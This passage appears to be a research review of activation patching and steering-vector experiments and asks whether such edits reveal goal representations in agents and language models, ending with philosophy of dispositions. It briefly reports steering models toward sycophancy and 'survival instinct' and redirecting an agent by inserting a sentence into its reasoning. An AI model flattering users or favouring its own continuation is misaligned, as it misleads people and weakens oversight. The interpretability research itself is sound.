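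They copied activations from one run into the other at four sites: all the grid tokens, only the tokens for the squares that differed, just before the model's reasoning, and just after it. At each site they patched layer 7, 15 or 23, or every layer at once. Patching a single layer never changed the agent's move (0 of 456 runs). The appendix reports that patching every layer always changed it, though the main text limits this to the grid tokens and the token immediately before the answer. In 144 control runs, where the patch should not have changed the best move, the agent's move never changed.

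Patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to changing the prompt. The grid can affect the model's answer only through the activations at the grid tokens, which later tokens draw on at each layer. If H_A stands for all of those activations when the prompt shows grid A, and R for the rest of the text, then

answer = F(H_A, R)

Replacing H_A with H_B gives F(H_B, R), which is the answer the model would give if the prompt showed grid B and the rest of the text stayed the same. We could therefore predict this result without knowing anything about how the model represents goals. Patching only the squares that differ is a slightly weaker edit, because later grid tokens may already contain information about the original squares.

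Patching every layer at the token just before the answer includes the last layer, from which the model computes its answer, so the edit copies the other run's answer. This edit therefore replaces the output, while the other successful edit replaces the input, so neither shows that an intermediate state represents the target.

A successful edit to such a state would have left the same doubt as the edit to channel 55 in the maze. This is because every prompt told the agent to reach G, and the two grids in each pair differed only in where things were.

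### Changing the reasoning instead

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed up this work with the same model and a 9×9 grid containing a key and a locked door. The agent was easy to redirect by editing its written reasoning. Given the prompt for one decision and part of the reasoning from another, the model assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the original move.

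Okcu and colleagues often changed the model's move by inserting one sentence claiming that its second-choice move was correct. The model always switched to that move if it had given the move it made without the insertion a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. Inserting a neutral sentence instead changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

Editing activations worked much less well. Okcu and colleagues edited activations at roughly the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could decode how decisively the model favoured one move. Adding a steering vector for a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random vector of equal size. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

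This is weak evidence that the model does not use what the probe found. The probe measured how decided the model was, but the edits tried to change its decision. The edits may also have come too late. The model typically wrote about 1,480 tokens of reasoning and settled on a move around halfway through, so it could still draw on most of the text in which it made the decision.

### Replacing a robot's forecast

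*MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested robot-control networks in simulation. One of them, Motus, predicts its next 16 movement commands and a short video of what will happen. In one task, the instruction was to pick up either a red or a blue block, with a green block also on the table.

In 38 of 40 pairs of trials, Motus first touched the same colour of block whether the instruction named red or blue. Its predicted videos indicated which block it would touch much more reliably than the instruction did. Li and colleagues could tell which block the robot was approaching in 77 of 80 videos, and the robot later touched that block every time. In 46 of those cases, the block was not the colour named in the instruction.

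To test whether the forecast also influences the robot's movements, they ran Motus on the same scene with each instruction. They then took the internal state for the first part of the predicted future from one run and inserted it into the other run, at the points where the part of Motus that generates movements uses it. They did this for 80 combinations of scene and instruction, made from 20 starting arrangements.

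They measured the shift in the planned movements towards the other run's requested block as

shift = (D_own − D_other) after the edit − (D_own − D_other) before it

D_own is the planned distance from the nearer gripper to the block named in the run's instruction, and D_other is the planned distance from the nearer gripper to the block named in the other run's instruction. Both are averaged over the 16 commands. Suppose the instruction names red, and the planned distances are 200 mm to red and 240 mm to blue. If the edit changes them to 201 mm and 239 mm, D_own − D_other goes from −40 mm to −38 mm, a shift of 2 mm towards blue.

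The edit changed the robot's planned joint angles by 0.030 radians on average. A scrambled edit of about the same size changed them by only 0.003 radians, so the network was responding to something specific in the forecast. But the edit didn't clearly redirect the planned movements to the other block. The average shift towards that block was just 0.560 mm, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.019 to 1.299 mm.

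The experiment could hardly have shown a change of target, because only two of the 80 comparisons paired runs with readable forecasts of different blocks, and both came from the same starting arrangement. In those two, the planned movements shifted by an average of 4.432 mm *away* from the block in the inserted forecast, but two related cases are too few to support a conclusion either way. Even changing the whole instruction produced an average shift of only 2.529 mm, so there was little effect for the forecast to pass on. Li and colleagues accept that their result does not rule out that forecasts influence the goal. They also did not let the robot carry out the edited commands.

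An edit can control a robot's movements almost completely without giving it a new goal. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded activations from π0.5, a robot-control network, while it did one task, then inserted them at every step while it faced a different scene. The robot followed the path from the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In a related test on a physical arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, where it picked up the wrong block or closed on empty air. The inserted activations made the robot repeat a movement instead of adapting it to reach the same outcome, so they fail Ward's test.

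### What a failed edit shows

A failed edit may mean that the network has no goal state to change. The grid agent has little need for one, because its prompt includes the goal at every step. But an edit can also fail when the network does have a goal state.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) and *Representation in large language models* (2025) both point out that the network may store the target in several places, so changing one copy may have no effect. The same can happen when many parts each make a small contribution. Suppose ten parts each add 1 to a total, and the agent goes left if the total is positive. Reversing one part lowers the total from 10 to 8, and the agent still goes left. An experimenter would have to reverse six parts to make the total negative. Editing the parts one at a time would never change the agent's move, even though together they completely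 determine it.

Networks can also compensate for an edit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies language models in which parts that previously did little take over when researchers remove the main ones. Its method removes the main parts first, then looks for others that have become important.

Arghal and colleagues think their agent's information about the grid is distributed across layers, which fits their results. But they patched either one layer or all of them, so they did not test whether the state is spread over only a few. Patching larger and larger groups of layers could show how many are needed. The best tokens to patch would be those between the grid and the answer, where the edit would not simply replace the input or the output.

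The edit may also be in the wrong place or of the wrong kind. Kobayashi and colleagues' edits, for example, worked best near the middle of their network. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026), the activations of a language model playing a board game contained a direction for whose turn it was. Steering along this direction never made the model switch between moves for X and moves for O, at any layer or strength. Very large random edits at the same sites did disrupt its moves. This makes it less likely that the steering failed only because those sites don't affect the output, though the random edits were unnaturally large.

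Finally, the probe may have found information that the network doesn't use, such as what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that mattered mainly to their truthfulness probe, the probe's reading shifted by 24%. Removing features that the model also used shifted the reading by only 5% but changed at least twice as many answers. So a large change in a probe's reading doesn't show that an edit changed anything the network uses.

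A second probe, later in the network, would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose researchers edit the goal's position in the grid agent's activations, and the agent's move stays the same. If the later probe still gives the original position, the network may have recovered it from another copy, or the edit may not have reached that part of the network. If the later probe gives the new position, the edit did reach it, and the agent may not be using that information or may be giving more weight to another copy.

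Failure to redirect the agent would be stronger evidence against a goal state if the same kind of edit, at the same site, could reliably change something else the agent acts on, such as its representation of where the walls are. Okcu and colleagues had no such comparison because they knew of no steering direction that reliably worked in GPT-OSS-20B.

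## Language-model edits that change a state and edits that only push the answer

The grid agent was hard to redirect by editing its activations, but many other edits to language models work well. A successful edit may have changed a state that the network goes on to use, or it may only have made one answer more likely, whatever the network was computing. To tell these apart, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, 2026) trained language models on a puzzle in which the two kinds of edit produce different answers.

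Their experiments concern task states, such as the current position in a puzzle, rather than goals. The same test applies to goals because both kinds of state should affect behaviour only in combination with something else. What a model should write next depends on the current position and the next instruction, and what an agent should do next depends on its goal and its surroundings. Researchers can edit either kind of state, vary the other factor, and check whether the behaviour changes as the edited state implies.

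### A puzzle with a hidden bit

Shih and colleagues gave the model a starting state and a list of moves, and trained it to write down the new state after every move. Each state has two visible bits and one hidden bit. The visible bits depend only on which moves the list contains, whereas the hidden bit also depends on their order. (It is hidden only in this sense, since the model writes it down with the others.)

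There are four moves and two versions of the rules, based on two mathematical groups called the quaternion and dihedral groups. In the quaternion version, two of the moves work like this:

- Q flips the first visible bit. It also flips the hidden bit if the first visible bit was 1.
- T flips the second visible bit. It also flips the hidden bit if the two visible bits were different.

Suppose all three bits start at 0. Q followed by T gives 11 for the visible bits and 1 for the hidden bit. T followed by Q gives the same visible bits, but the hidden bit is 0. A model that only counted the moves could not tell these two states apart.

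The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. After training it on the puzzle, Shih and colleagues gave it a correct record of the states so far and edited its activations at the token for the current hidden bit:

z' = z + P(μ_new − μ_old)

Here z is the list of 3,584 activations at that token in layer 12. μ_old is the average list for the current state, and μ_new is the average for the same state with the hidden bit flipped. The edit is low-rank because P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along 16 chosen directions. The text stays the same, so it still shows the old hidden bit.

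Suppose the visible bits are 11, the hidden bit is 1, and the edit changes the hidden bit to 0. The table shows the next hidden bit under each move.

| Next move | No edit | Model applies the move to the edited bit | Edit only pushes the answer "0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the experimenter only tried T, the last two columns would look the same. Trying Q as well separates them.

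### Changing the move after the edit

The next hidden bit agreed with the edited state at a rate of 0.80 in the quaternion version and 0.91 in the dihedral version. Edits of the same rank in random directions, or in directions outside the chosen 16, gave a rate of about 0.02.

In a move-swap control, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move, using cases where the two moves lead to different hidden bits. The model's answers matched the move it received more often than the other move, by 57 percentage points in the quaternion version and 68 in the dihedral one. An edit that always pushed the same answer would have produced a difference of zero.

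Another control tested whether an edit might copy over the other run's answer as well as its state. Shih and colleagues patched in activations from a real run that was in the desired state but whose next move led to the opposite hidden bit. The model followed its own next move in 80% of quaternion cases and 90% of dihedral cases, and repeated the other run's answer in the rest. A second model they trained, Mistral-7B, had agreement rates of 0.93 and 0.94 and also passed both controls.

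These results are good evidence that the model applies its next move to the edited bit, but the edit could instead have made the model invert whatever answer it was about to give. Both would produce the same answers, because under these rules flipping the current hidden bit always flips the next one, whichever move comes next. The second explanation seems less natural, but testing it would require a hidden variable with at least three values, which different moves could rearrange in different ways.

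Even in models that had never learnt to write down the intermediate states, the hidden bit was perfectly readable at the edited token, because the token itself was in the text. In those models, the same edit left the next hidden bit at about chance. This is another case of a readable state that does not drive the next step, but a mild one, because these models were mostly poor at working out the next state anyway.

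Shih and colleagues also traced how the edit reached the answer. In the quaternion version, blocking one attention link between the edited token and the point where the model predicts the next hidden bit removed 94% of the effect. With the link blocked, the model still got about 80% of its ordinary predictions right, so it may have another way to obtain the hidden bit when there is no edit. In the dihedral version, no single link accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and blocking a set of four removed 69%.

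When the model wrote its own record of the states, the edit still changed the next hidden bit as intended in 66% of quaternion cases and 90% of dihedral cases. The final answer matched the edited state in 72% and 85% of cases, respectively. The final answers add less evidence than they seem to, because once the model has written down a changed state, later steps can follow from the text.

Researchers could run a similar test on a maze agent by editing its target and then moving the walls. The prediction would be less exact than in the puzzle, where Shih and colleagues knew the update rule because they had trained the model on it. An agent may pursue a goal by a poor route, so researchers would need to decide beforehand which steps count as pursuing it. Even if the agent passed, the edit could have changed either a goal or a belief. The edited bit in the puzzle is more like a false belief,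 since it gives the model a wrong record of where it is.

### Function vectors far larger than natural changes

Shih and colleagues then studied function vectors, a widely used kind of steering vector. To make one, researchers give a model prompts with examples of a task, such as "dog → perro, cat → gato". They find the attention heads (parts of the network that move information between tokens) that contribute most to the right answer, and average those heads' outputs over many prompts. Adding this average to the activations for another prompt often makes the model perform the task.

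A function vector for the quaternion puzzle produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the low-rank edit. But it changed the activations by about twice as much, and only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay within the 16 directions of the low-rank edit. The two edits had similar effects on the answer but made mostly different changes inside the network. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that later layers might still convert one change into the other.

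Nobody knows the update rule for ordinary language tasks, so the researchers could not repeat the full test. Instead, they tested whether a function vector recreates the activation the model naturally has when it performs the task. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B on translating English into Spanish. The edits started from a shuffled prompt, in which the ten examples pair words wrongly, such as "dog → gato".

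They scored each edit by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, and divided this by the gain from a reference edit:

E = average gain from the edit / average gain from the reference edit

The reference edit replaces the final token's activations with those from the correctly paired prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. With this edit, both models favoured the right answer on all 64 test prompts. Like the every-layer patch in the grid agent, the edit includes the last layer and so partly copies the answer, but other edits can still be compared against it.

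| Edit | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, full size | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Model's own activation, one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Natural change for that prompt, enlarged | 61.2% | −10.1% |
| Average natural change, enlarged | 61.3% | 8.5% |
| Another task's function vector | 66.5% | −2.8% |
| Random direction | 17.5% | −31.6% |

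The last four edits had the same length as the full-size function vector. That length was 77 times the typical difference between the shuffled and correct activations in Qwen, and 26 times in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shrank the vectors to the size of that typical difference, the vectors lost almost all their effect. Patching in the activation from the correct prompt at that one layer had almost no effect either.

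The function vectors therefore did not work by recreating the model's natural activation at the layer where Shih and colleagues added them. This result does not rule out an internal state for the task, because the one-layer patch changed only the final token, and later layers could still use the wrongly paired examples. Shih and colleagues accept that a task state could be at another token or layer, spread over several, or formed later in the network.

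The task representation may form later, because the attention heads that supplied the vectors are all in later layers than those where the vectors were added (layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama). A normal run may not yet represent the task at the final token when the patch is applied. If so, the natural activation contained little information about the task. Repeating the patch just after those heads would be a fairer test.

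In Llama, only the function vector for the right task clearly helped, but in Qwen, a function vector for a different task worked slightly better. The scoring may partly explain the Qwen result. The wrong answer was another word from the same set of answers, such as the past tense of a different verb, so any edit that made Qwen respond more strongly to the word in the question could have raised the score.

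Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so the contrast may be due to the task or layer rather than the model.

### Following the answer or the label

In a further test, Shih and colleagues gave two possible answers arbitrary labels and swapped which label stood for the right one. Let g₀ be the edit's effect on the model's preference for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is right, and g₁ the same effect when label 1 is right. They calculated

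S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

An edit that favours the right answer by one unit has g₀ = 1 and g₁ = −1, so S = 1 and T = 0. An edit that favours label 0 by one unit, whatever that label stands for, has g₀ = g₁ = 1, so S = 0 and T = 1.

The function vectors do not supply a general signal for the correct answer. S was −0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama, so the vectors shifted the output slightly towards the wrong answer. T was −1.09 in Qwen and 0.23 in Llama, so the main effect in Qwen was a push towards label 1, regardless of its meaning. Both models could use the labels without the edit: Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%.

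The researchers also added each vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again later. If the network had used the vector to set up a lasting state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. So the vector had to stay in place for most of the computation, unlike a setting that the network needs to read only once.

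### Truthfulness edits that also work in random heads

Researchers often take a successful edit as evidence of where something is located in a network. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example where this inference fails. They repeated an earlier experiment that had made the language model Alpaca-7B more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads.

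They used questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They trained a probe on each head to distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. The edit added a vector to each selected head's output, based on the difference between that head's average activations for truthful and untruthful answers. They scored the model by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, so it could not score well just by giving noncommittal answers.

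The evidence for these 16 heads looked strong at first. Wang and Veitch made the same kind of edit in 16 random sets of 16 heads, and the selected heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Editing many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

But the probes and the edits relied on the same activations. If a probe cannot separate truthful from untruthful answers at some head, the difference between the average activations for the two may be mostly noise. An edit based on that difference is then likely to fail, even if a better edit at that head would work. Wang and Veitch therefore trained an edit for each location to make truthful answers more likely relative to untruthful ones.

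Trained edits to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training that could alter the output of every head. Edits to random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them, none with high probe accuracy, also matched the full training. If that sample is typical, editing any one of about 200 of the 1,024 heads would match it.

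They conclude that edits of this kind cannot by themselves show that a behaviour is localised. This seems right, but the trained edits were also very flexible. At each layer, the edit had the form

change = (a · o) × Wb

Here o is the combined output of all 32 heads in the layer, W is the matrix that passes head outputs to the rest of the network, and a and b are lists of trained numbers. Only b was limited to the chosen heads. The strength of an edit to a single head could therefore depend on the other 31 heads, and training had already adjusted the edit to favour particular answers. The chosen head may just have been a convenient place to insert the result.

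The same worry applies to any redirection experiment that trains its edits on the desired behaviour, as Kobayashi and colleagues did with their subgoals. An edit that follows a simple rule, like the one to channel 55 in the maze, is less likely to supply the answer itself.

Where an edit is made can matter more in one network than in another. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the layers that seem most important for recalling facts with the layers where edits to those facts work best. The two matched closely in one model, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In another, edits worked over a much wider range of layers, and the correlation was 0.33.

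### Different vectors, similar behaviour

Even at a single location, a successful steering vector may not be the only one that works. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many vectors can have the same effect. For small edits, the change in the network's output is approximately

change in output ≈ αJv

where v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and J is a matrix that gives the effect of each activation on each output. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv. Adding any amount of v₀ to the steering vector leaves the output the same.

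Suppose the output depends on only the first of two activations. The vectors (3, 0) and (3, 50) then have identical effects. A researcher who found (3, 50) might wrongly conclude that the behaviour mainly involves the second activation.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in two language models. For each trait, they computed one vector from the average difference between contrasting prompts and another from the direction in which the activations varied most. The two vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. But their effects on the trait always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

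The argument relies on an approximation that becomes less accurate for large edits. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so the proof does not show that any single v₀ has no effect across all prompts. The two kinds of vector could also have scored similarly because neither changed the trait much.

Another of their tests shows that vectors can score alike without being interchangeable. When they added a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector, the model's raw output scores changed 54% to 105% as much as they had under steering. It is therefore too strong to claim that the vectors are behaviourally indistinguishable. The weaker claim that several different vectors can produce the same measured trait is enough to undermine the inference that one successful vector is *the* representation of that trait.

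The effect of steering depends on which vector is added. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested steering vectors for seven behaviours in four chat models. At 109 chosen settings, they moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Random vectors of the same length and vectors computed from examples with shuffled labels had almost no effect on average. Random vectors that disrupted unrelated outputs as much as the steering vectors did also failed to produce the shift.

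Both results can be true, because a random vector usually lacks the part that produces the behaviour, but adding one to a working vector may leave that part in place. Raj also points out that the success of a learned direction does not make it a unique representation. The seven behaviours included "survival instinct" and "corrigibility", which sound like goals, but the main measure was which of two written answers the model preferred. An edit could raise the probability of one answer by pushing the model towards it, without changing what the model pursues.

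### Controls for a claim about a goal

These experiments suggest four controls for researchers who redirect an agent and want to claim that the edited state represents its goal.

| Control | How to run it on a maze agent | Result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-sized edit | Copy in activations from a run where the agent seeks the new target | Only edits far outside the normal range redirect the agent |
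| Equal-sized directions | Add random vectors, and vectors for other targets, of the same length | They send the agent to the same target about as often |
| Other locations | Make an edit by the same rule where probes find no information about the target | It works equally well there |
| Changed situation | Keep the edit fixed and change the start, the walls or the position of the target object | The agent repeats its old moves |

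A natural-sized edit can still produce an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how with a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It answers A if any of three units is active. One of the units computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

from four earlier activations. In normal use, these are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit gives 0 for all of them, so the network normally relies on the other two units to recognise class A.

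The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The normally silent unit now outputs 0.5, the other two output 0, and the network gives the expected answer, A, through a route it never uses on its own.

Here the edit has a length of 0.87, which is shorter than the distance between any real A state and any real B state, so checking its size would not have revealed the problem. Copying a complete set of activations from a real run is safer, but copying only some of them can still create a combination that never occurs naturally. This control is especially important for the maze edit of +5.5, which was far above the channel's normal values. However, an agent that does not respond to natural-sized edits may still have a goal state, because a larger edit may be needed to outweigh other copies of the goal.

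Qwen's results show why it is not enough to compare a vector only with random ones. A random vector had about a third of the function vector's effect, so the function vector looked fairly specific until Shih and colleagues tried the other task's vector. For an agent that can seek cheese or a key, the most useful comparison is between the vectors for those two targets. If both vectors send it to the key, they may only be weakening its usual preference for cheese. Vectors for things that are not targets, such as wall positions, would provide a further check.

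If an edit also redirects the agent when made somewhere other than the location thought to hold the goal, there are two possible explanations. The network may have several copies of the goal, or the edit may itself supply what the agent needs to reach the target. Probing each location before editing it would help, because the second explanation is more likely if an edit works where no information about the target can be read. Using one fixed rule for all the edits, instead of training a new edit for each location, would also limit how much information they can supply.

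Changing the situation is the most informative of the four controls for a claim about goals, because it tests how the network uses the edited state. An edit with a function vector can easily seem general until someone changes the format of the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) made separate function vectors for the antonym task from open-ended English prompts, open-ended French prompts and multiple-choice prompts. They added each vector to an English prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with the word "salty".

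The function vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models tested. The vector from French prompts mainly promoted the beginnings of French words. The multiple-choice vector raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in its source prompts began with a bracket. Someone who tested only the English vector could easily have mistaken it for a general representation of "antonym".

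Opiełka and colleagues also built vectors from attention heads whose activations were similar for the same concept in every format. These vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. The heads were almost entirely different from those used for the function vectors. The new vectors generally had smaller effects than function vectors in a matching format, and they did little when the prompt contained no examples of antonyms. Researchers who choose the state whose edit has the largest effect could therefore overlook a more general one.

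Raj found a similar problem in free writing with vectors that had worked in both directions on multiple-choice questions. Steering towards sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) raised its average score on a 0–4 scale from 2.29 to 2.77, and steering away lowered it to 1.35. But for hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

In a redirection experiment, researchers should finalize the edit before choosing the new situation, so that they cannot tune the edit to suit it. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) take a similar precaution with task states in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*. They record a model's internal state before choosing which operation the model must perform next.

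## The view that having a goal is only a pattern of dispositions

The four controls test whether an edited state represents a goal. But some philosophers think an agent can have a goal without any state that represents it, because having a goal is just being disposed to act in certain ways. On this view, an edit that changes those dispositions enough changes the goal, even if the edited state affects behavior without representing a goal.

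### Dennett's intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. This lets us predict that a chess computer will not take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

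Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great detail really has beliefs and desires. He considers this an objective fact about the system, but thinks we can confirm it only by seeing how well the strategy works. He also warns against picturing beliefs and desires as sentences stored in the head. Language lets people state very specific desires, such as a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette, but he thinks these are a special case and may be a poor model for the rest.

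The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave a more exact definition, which Goldstein and Levinstein quote in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). To desire an outcome is to be inclined to do things that would help produce it if one's beliefs were true. This definition does not settle whether the edit to channel 55 changed a goal or a belief, because either change would explain the mouse's route to an empty square. A dispositionalist, like a representationalist, would have to find out what the edited mouse does in other situations.

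### Attitudes as something like personality traits

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, applies this view to wanting, valuing, fearing and every other attitude. He argues that having an attitude is mainly a matter of matching the pattern of dispositions that people regard as characteristic of it. He compares attitudes to personality traits. An extravert is someone who enjoys parties, talks a lot and likes meeting people, and we can call someone an extravert without finding a representation of extraversion in their brain.

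He supports this with two imagined cases. In one, a scan finds that Andi has whatever brain state a rival theory equates with believing that giraffes are born six feet tall, but she would guess three feet if asked and would be surprised to hear the truth. Schwitzgebel thinks she does not have the belief. In the other, aliens happily trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, make plans to get more molybdenum and feel pleased when they succeed. He thinks they value molybdenum over gold, whatever is inside them.

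This approach handles mixed cases easily. The maze mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Schwitzgebel says that someone with similarly divided dispositions "kind of" has the attitude in question. On this view, once we have described when the mouse goes to each place, there is no further fact about what it really wants.

Schwitzgebel's own account also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a network without conscious experiences would be a borderline case at best. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he proposes the term "belief*" for a believer's pattern of behaviour, without any commitment to consciousness. A similar term, "goal*", would be enough for maze and game agents.

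### Having a goal and representing one

A dispositionalist can accept that a system has a goal while denying that a given state inside it represents that goal. After the transplant, the Craftax agent hunted cows in many different game worlds. A dispositionalist can say that it had acquired the goal of killing cows, even if the new weights only strengthened its reflexes and no state in the network represented that goal.

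Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about a feature in a language model that is active when the model flatters its user. Researchers labelled the feature "sycophancy", but a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may correspond to a behavioural disposition or a character trait rather than the concept.

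The reverse is also possible. A chess program might represent its opponent's plan to checkmate it, but being checkmated is not the program's goal.

A dispositionalist can deny that every redirection changes a goal. Turning a steering wheel makes a car go left, but it does not dispose the car to reach any particular place. We can predict the turn from the design stance, using only how the car is built to work, so attributing a goal to the car would add nothing. Changing the agent's starting point and the walls is therefore still a useful test, although for a dispositionalist it tests whether the whole agent has a goal rather than whether the edited state represents one.

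Temporary edits are harder to classify. Schwitzgebel's dispositions hold only when other things are equal, and he lists "manipulation by evil neuroscientists" among the things that can excuse an exception. Mini and colleagues had to repeat their edit at every step, so a dispositionalist could say that they were interfering with a mouse whose goal stayed the same. The Craftax transplant changed the agent's weights, and its new behaviour continued without further interference, so it is more plausible that the agent acquired a new goal. It is unclear whether a permanent edit to activations would also give an agent a new goal.

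An edit may also change only some of the relevant dispositions. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers takes this as a sign that the method had not found a robust representation. A dispositionalist could say that the model partly believed the tower was in Rome.

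### Two agents with the same behaviour

Suppose two agents navigate the same mazes, each containing a red ball, a blue key and a green cup. A red, blue or green lamp shows which object earns a reward. Both agents always take the same route to the correct object.

The slot agent has one state that stores the colour and shape of its current target. The lamp sets this state, and a single route-finder combines it with a map of the maze. The list agent has three long lists of rules, one for each object. Each rule links a lamp colour and a picture of the maze directly to a move, so no state stands for the target. The agents behave identically, but an experimenter would have to edit them differently.

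| Desired change | Slot agent | List agent |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the blue key when the lamp is red | Write "blue key" in the slot | Make it misread the lamp as blue |
| Go to a red key, which no lamp colour calls for | Write "red key" in the slot | Add a new list of rules |
| Cope with a new kind of door | Change the route-finder | Change all three lists |

Dennett's strategy predicts both agents equally well, so it attributes the same goals to them. Schwitzgebel would presumably agree, since he says that low-level architecture does not matter to what someone believes. He imagines that we invent the word "schmelief" for the beliefs of people who act, think and feel as we do but have a different architecture. We would then want a third word for what belief and schmelief have in common. He expects that word to be more useful than the other two, because we usually care about what people will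 do and feel rather than how their minds are built.

A response to an edit could itself be called a disposition, since the slot agent is disposed to seek a red key if someone writes "red key" in its slot and the list agent is not. But if all such responses counted, two people with the same opinions would have different beliefs whenever brain surgery would affect them differently. It seems reasonable to exclude responses to edits, as Schwitzgebel's exception for neuroscientists suggests.

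It is harder to exclude differences in how the agents learn. If red keys started to be rewarded when a yellow lamp was on, the slot agent might only have to learn what to write in its slot, whereas the list agent would need a new set of rules. The agents would then behave differently even if no one had edited their internal states. A dispositionalist can accept that the agents differ in how easily they acquire new goals and still say that they had the same goals before the yellow lamp appeared.

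### The representationalist's answer

Schwitzgebel's *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023) defines representationalism as the view that a person believes something when a representation with the right content plays the right causal role in their thinking. Applied to goals, this view implies that the slot agent has a goal in a sense that the list agent does not. The content of the slot helps to cause every step towards the ball, which explains why writing "red key" there redirects the agent in any maze. Saying that the list agent wants the ball summarises what its rules do, but the want is not a separate cause.

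A representationalist can also hold that the way attitudes change is more than a detail of how an agent is built. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) argue in *Against dispositionalism* that what makes something a belief depends on general truths about how beliefs are acquired, stored and changed. If the same holds for goals, the two agents could have different goals while behaving identically.

This answer requires a representationalist to say which goals have their own representation. Schwitzgebel raises the equivalent problem for beliefs in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025). Someone who believes there are a few beers in the fridge also believes there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. Nobody could store each of these beliefs separately, so representationalists distinguish a few stored "core" beliefs from the many that follow quickly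 from them. Schwitzgebel objects that no evidence supports such a sharp division and that it is hard to see how anyone could test for one.

Editing can be used to test for it in artificial networks. If a robot wants to deliver a parcel by noon, it presumably also wants to deliver it by one o'clock. Researchers could change the state that seems to represent noon and see whether the robot's other deadlines also change. If they do, they probably depend on the edited state. If each deadline needs its own edit, the robot may be more like the list agent.

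*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues that an animal looks for food in many different ways, and that its physiology is unlikely to show what these have in common. Explaining them all by the animal's desire for food reveals a pattern that a physiological description would miss. By this reasoning, the list agent is particularly well suited to explanation by a goal, because reaching the ball may be all that its ball rules have in common. In the slot agent, the content of the slot already explains mechanically what the moves have in common. So explaining behaviour by a goal does not require finding one state that represents the goal.

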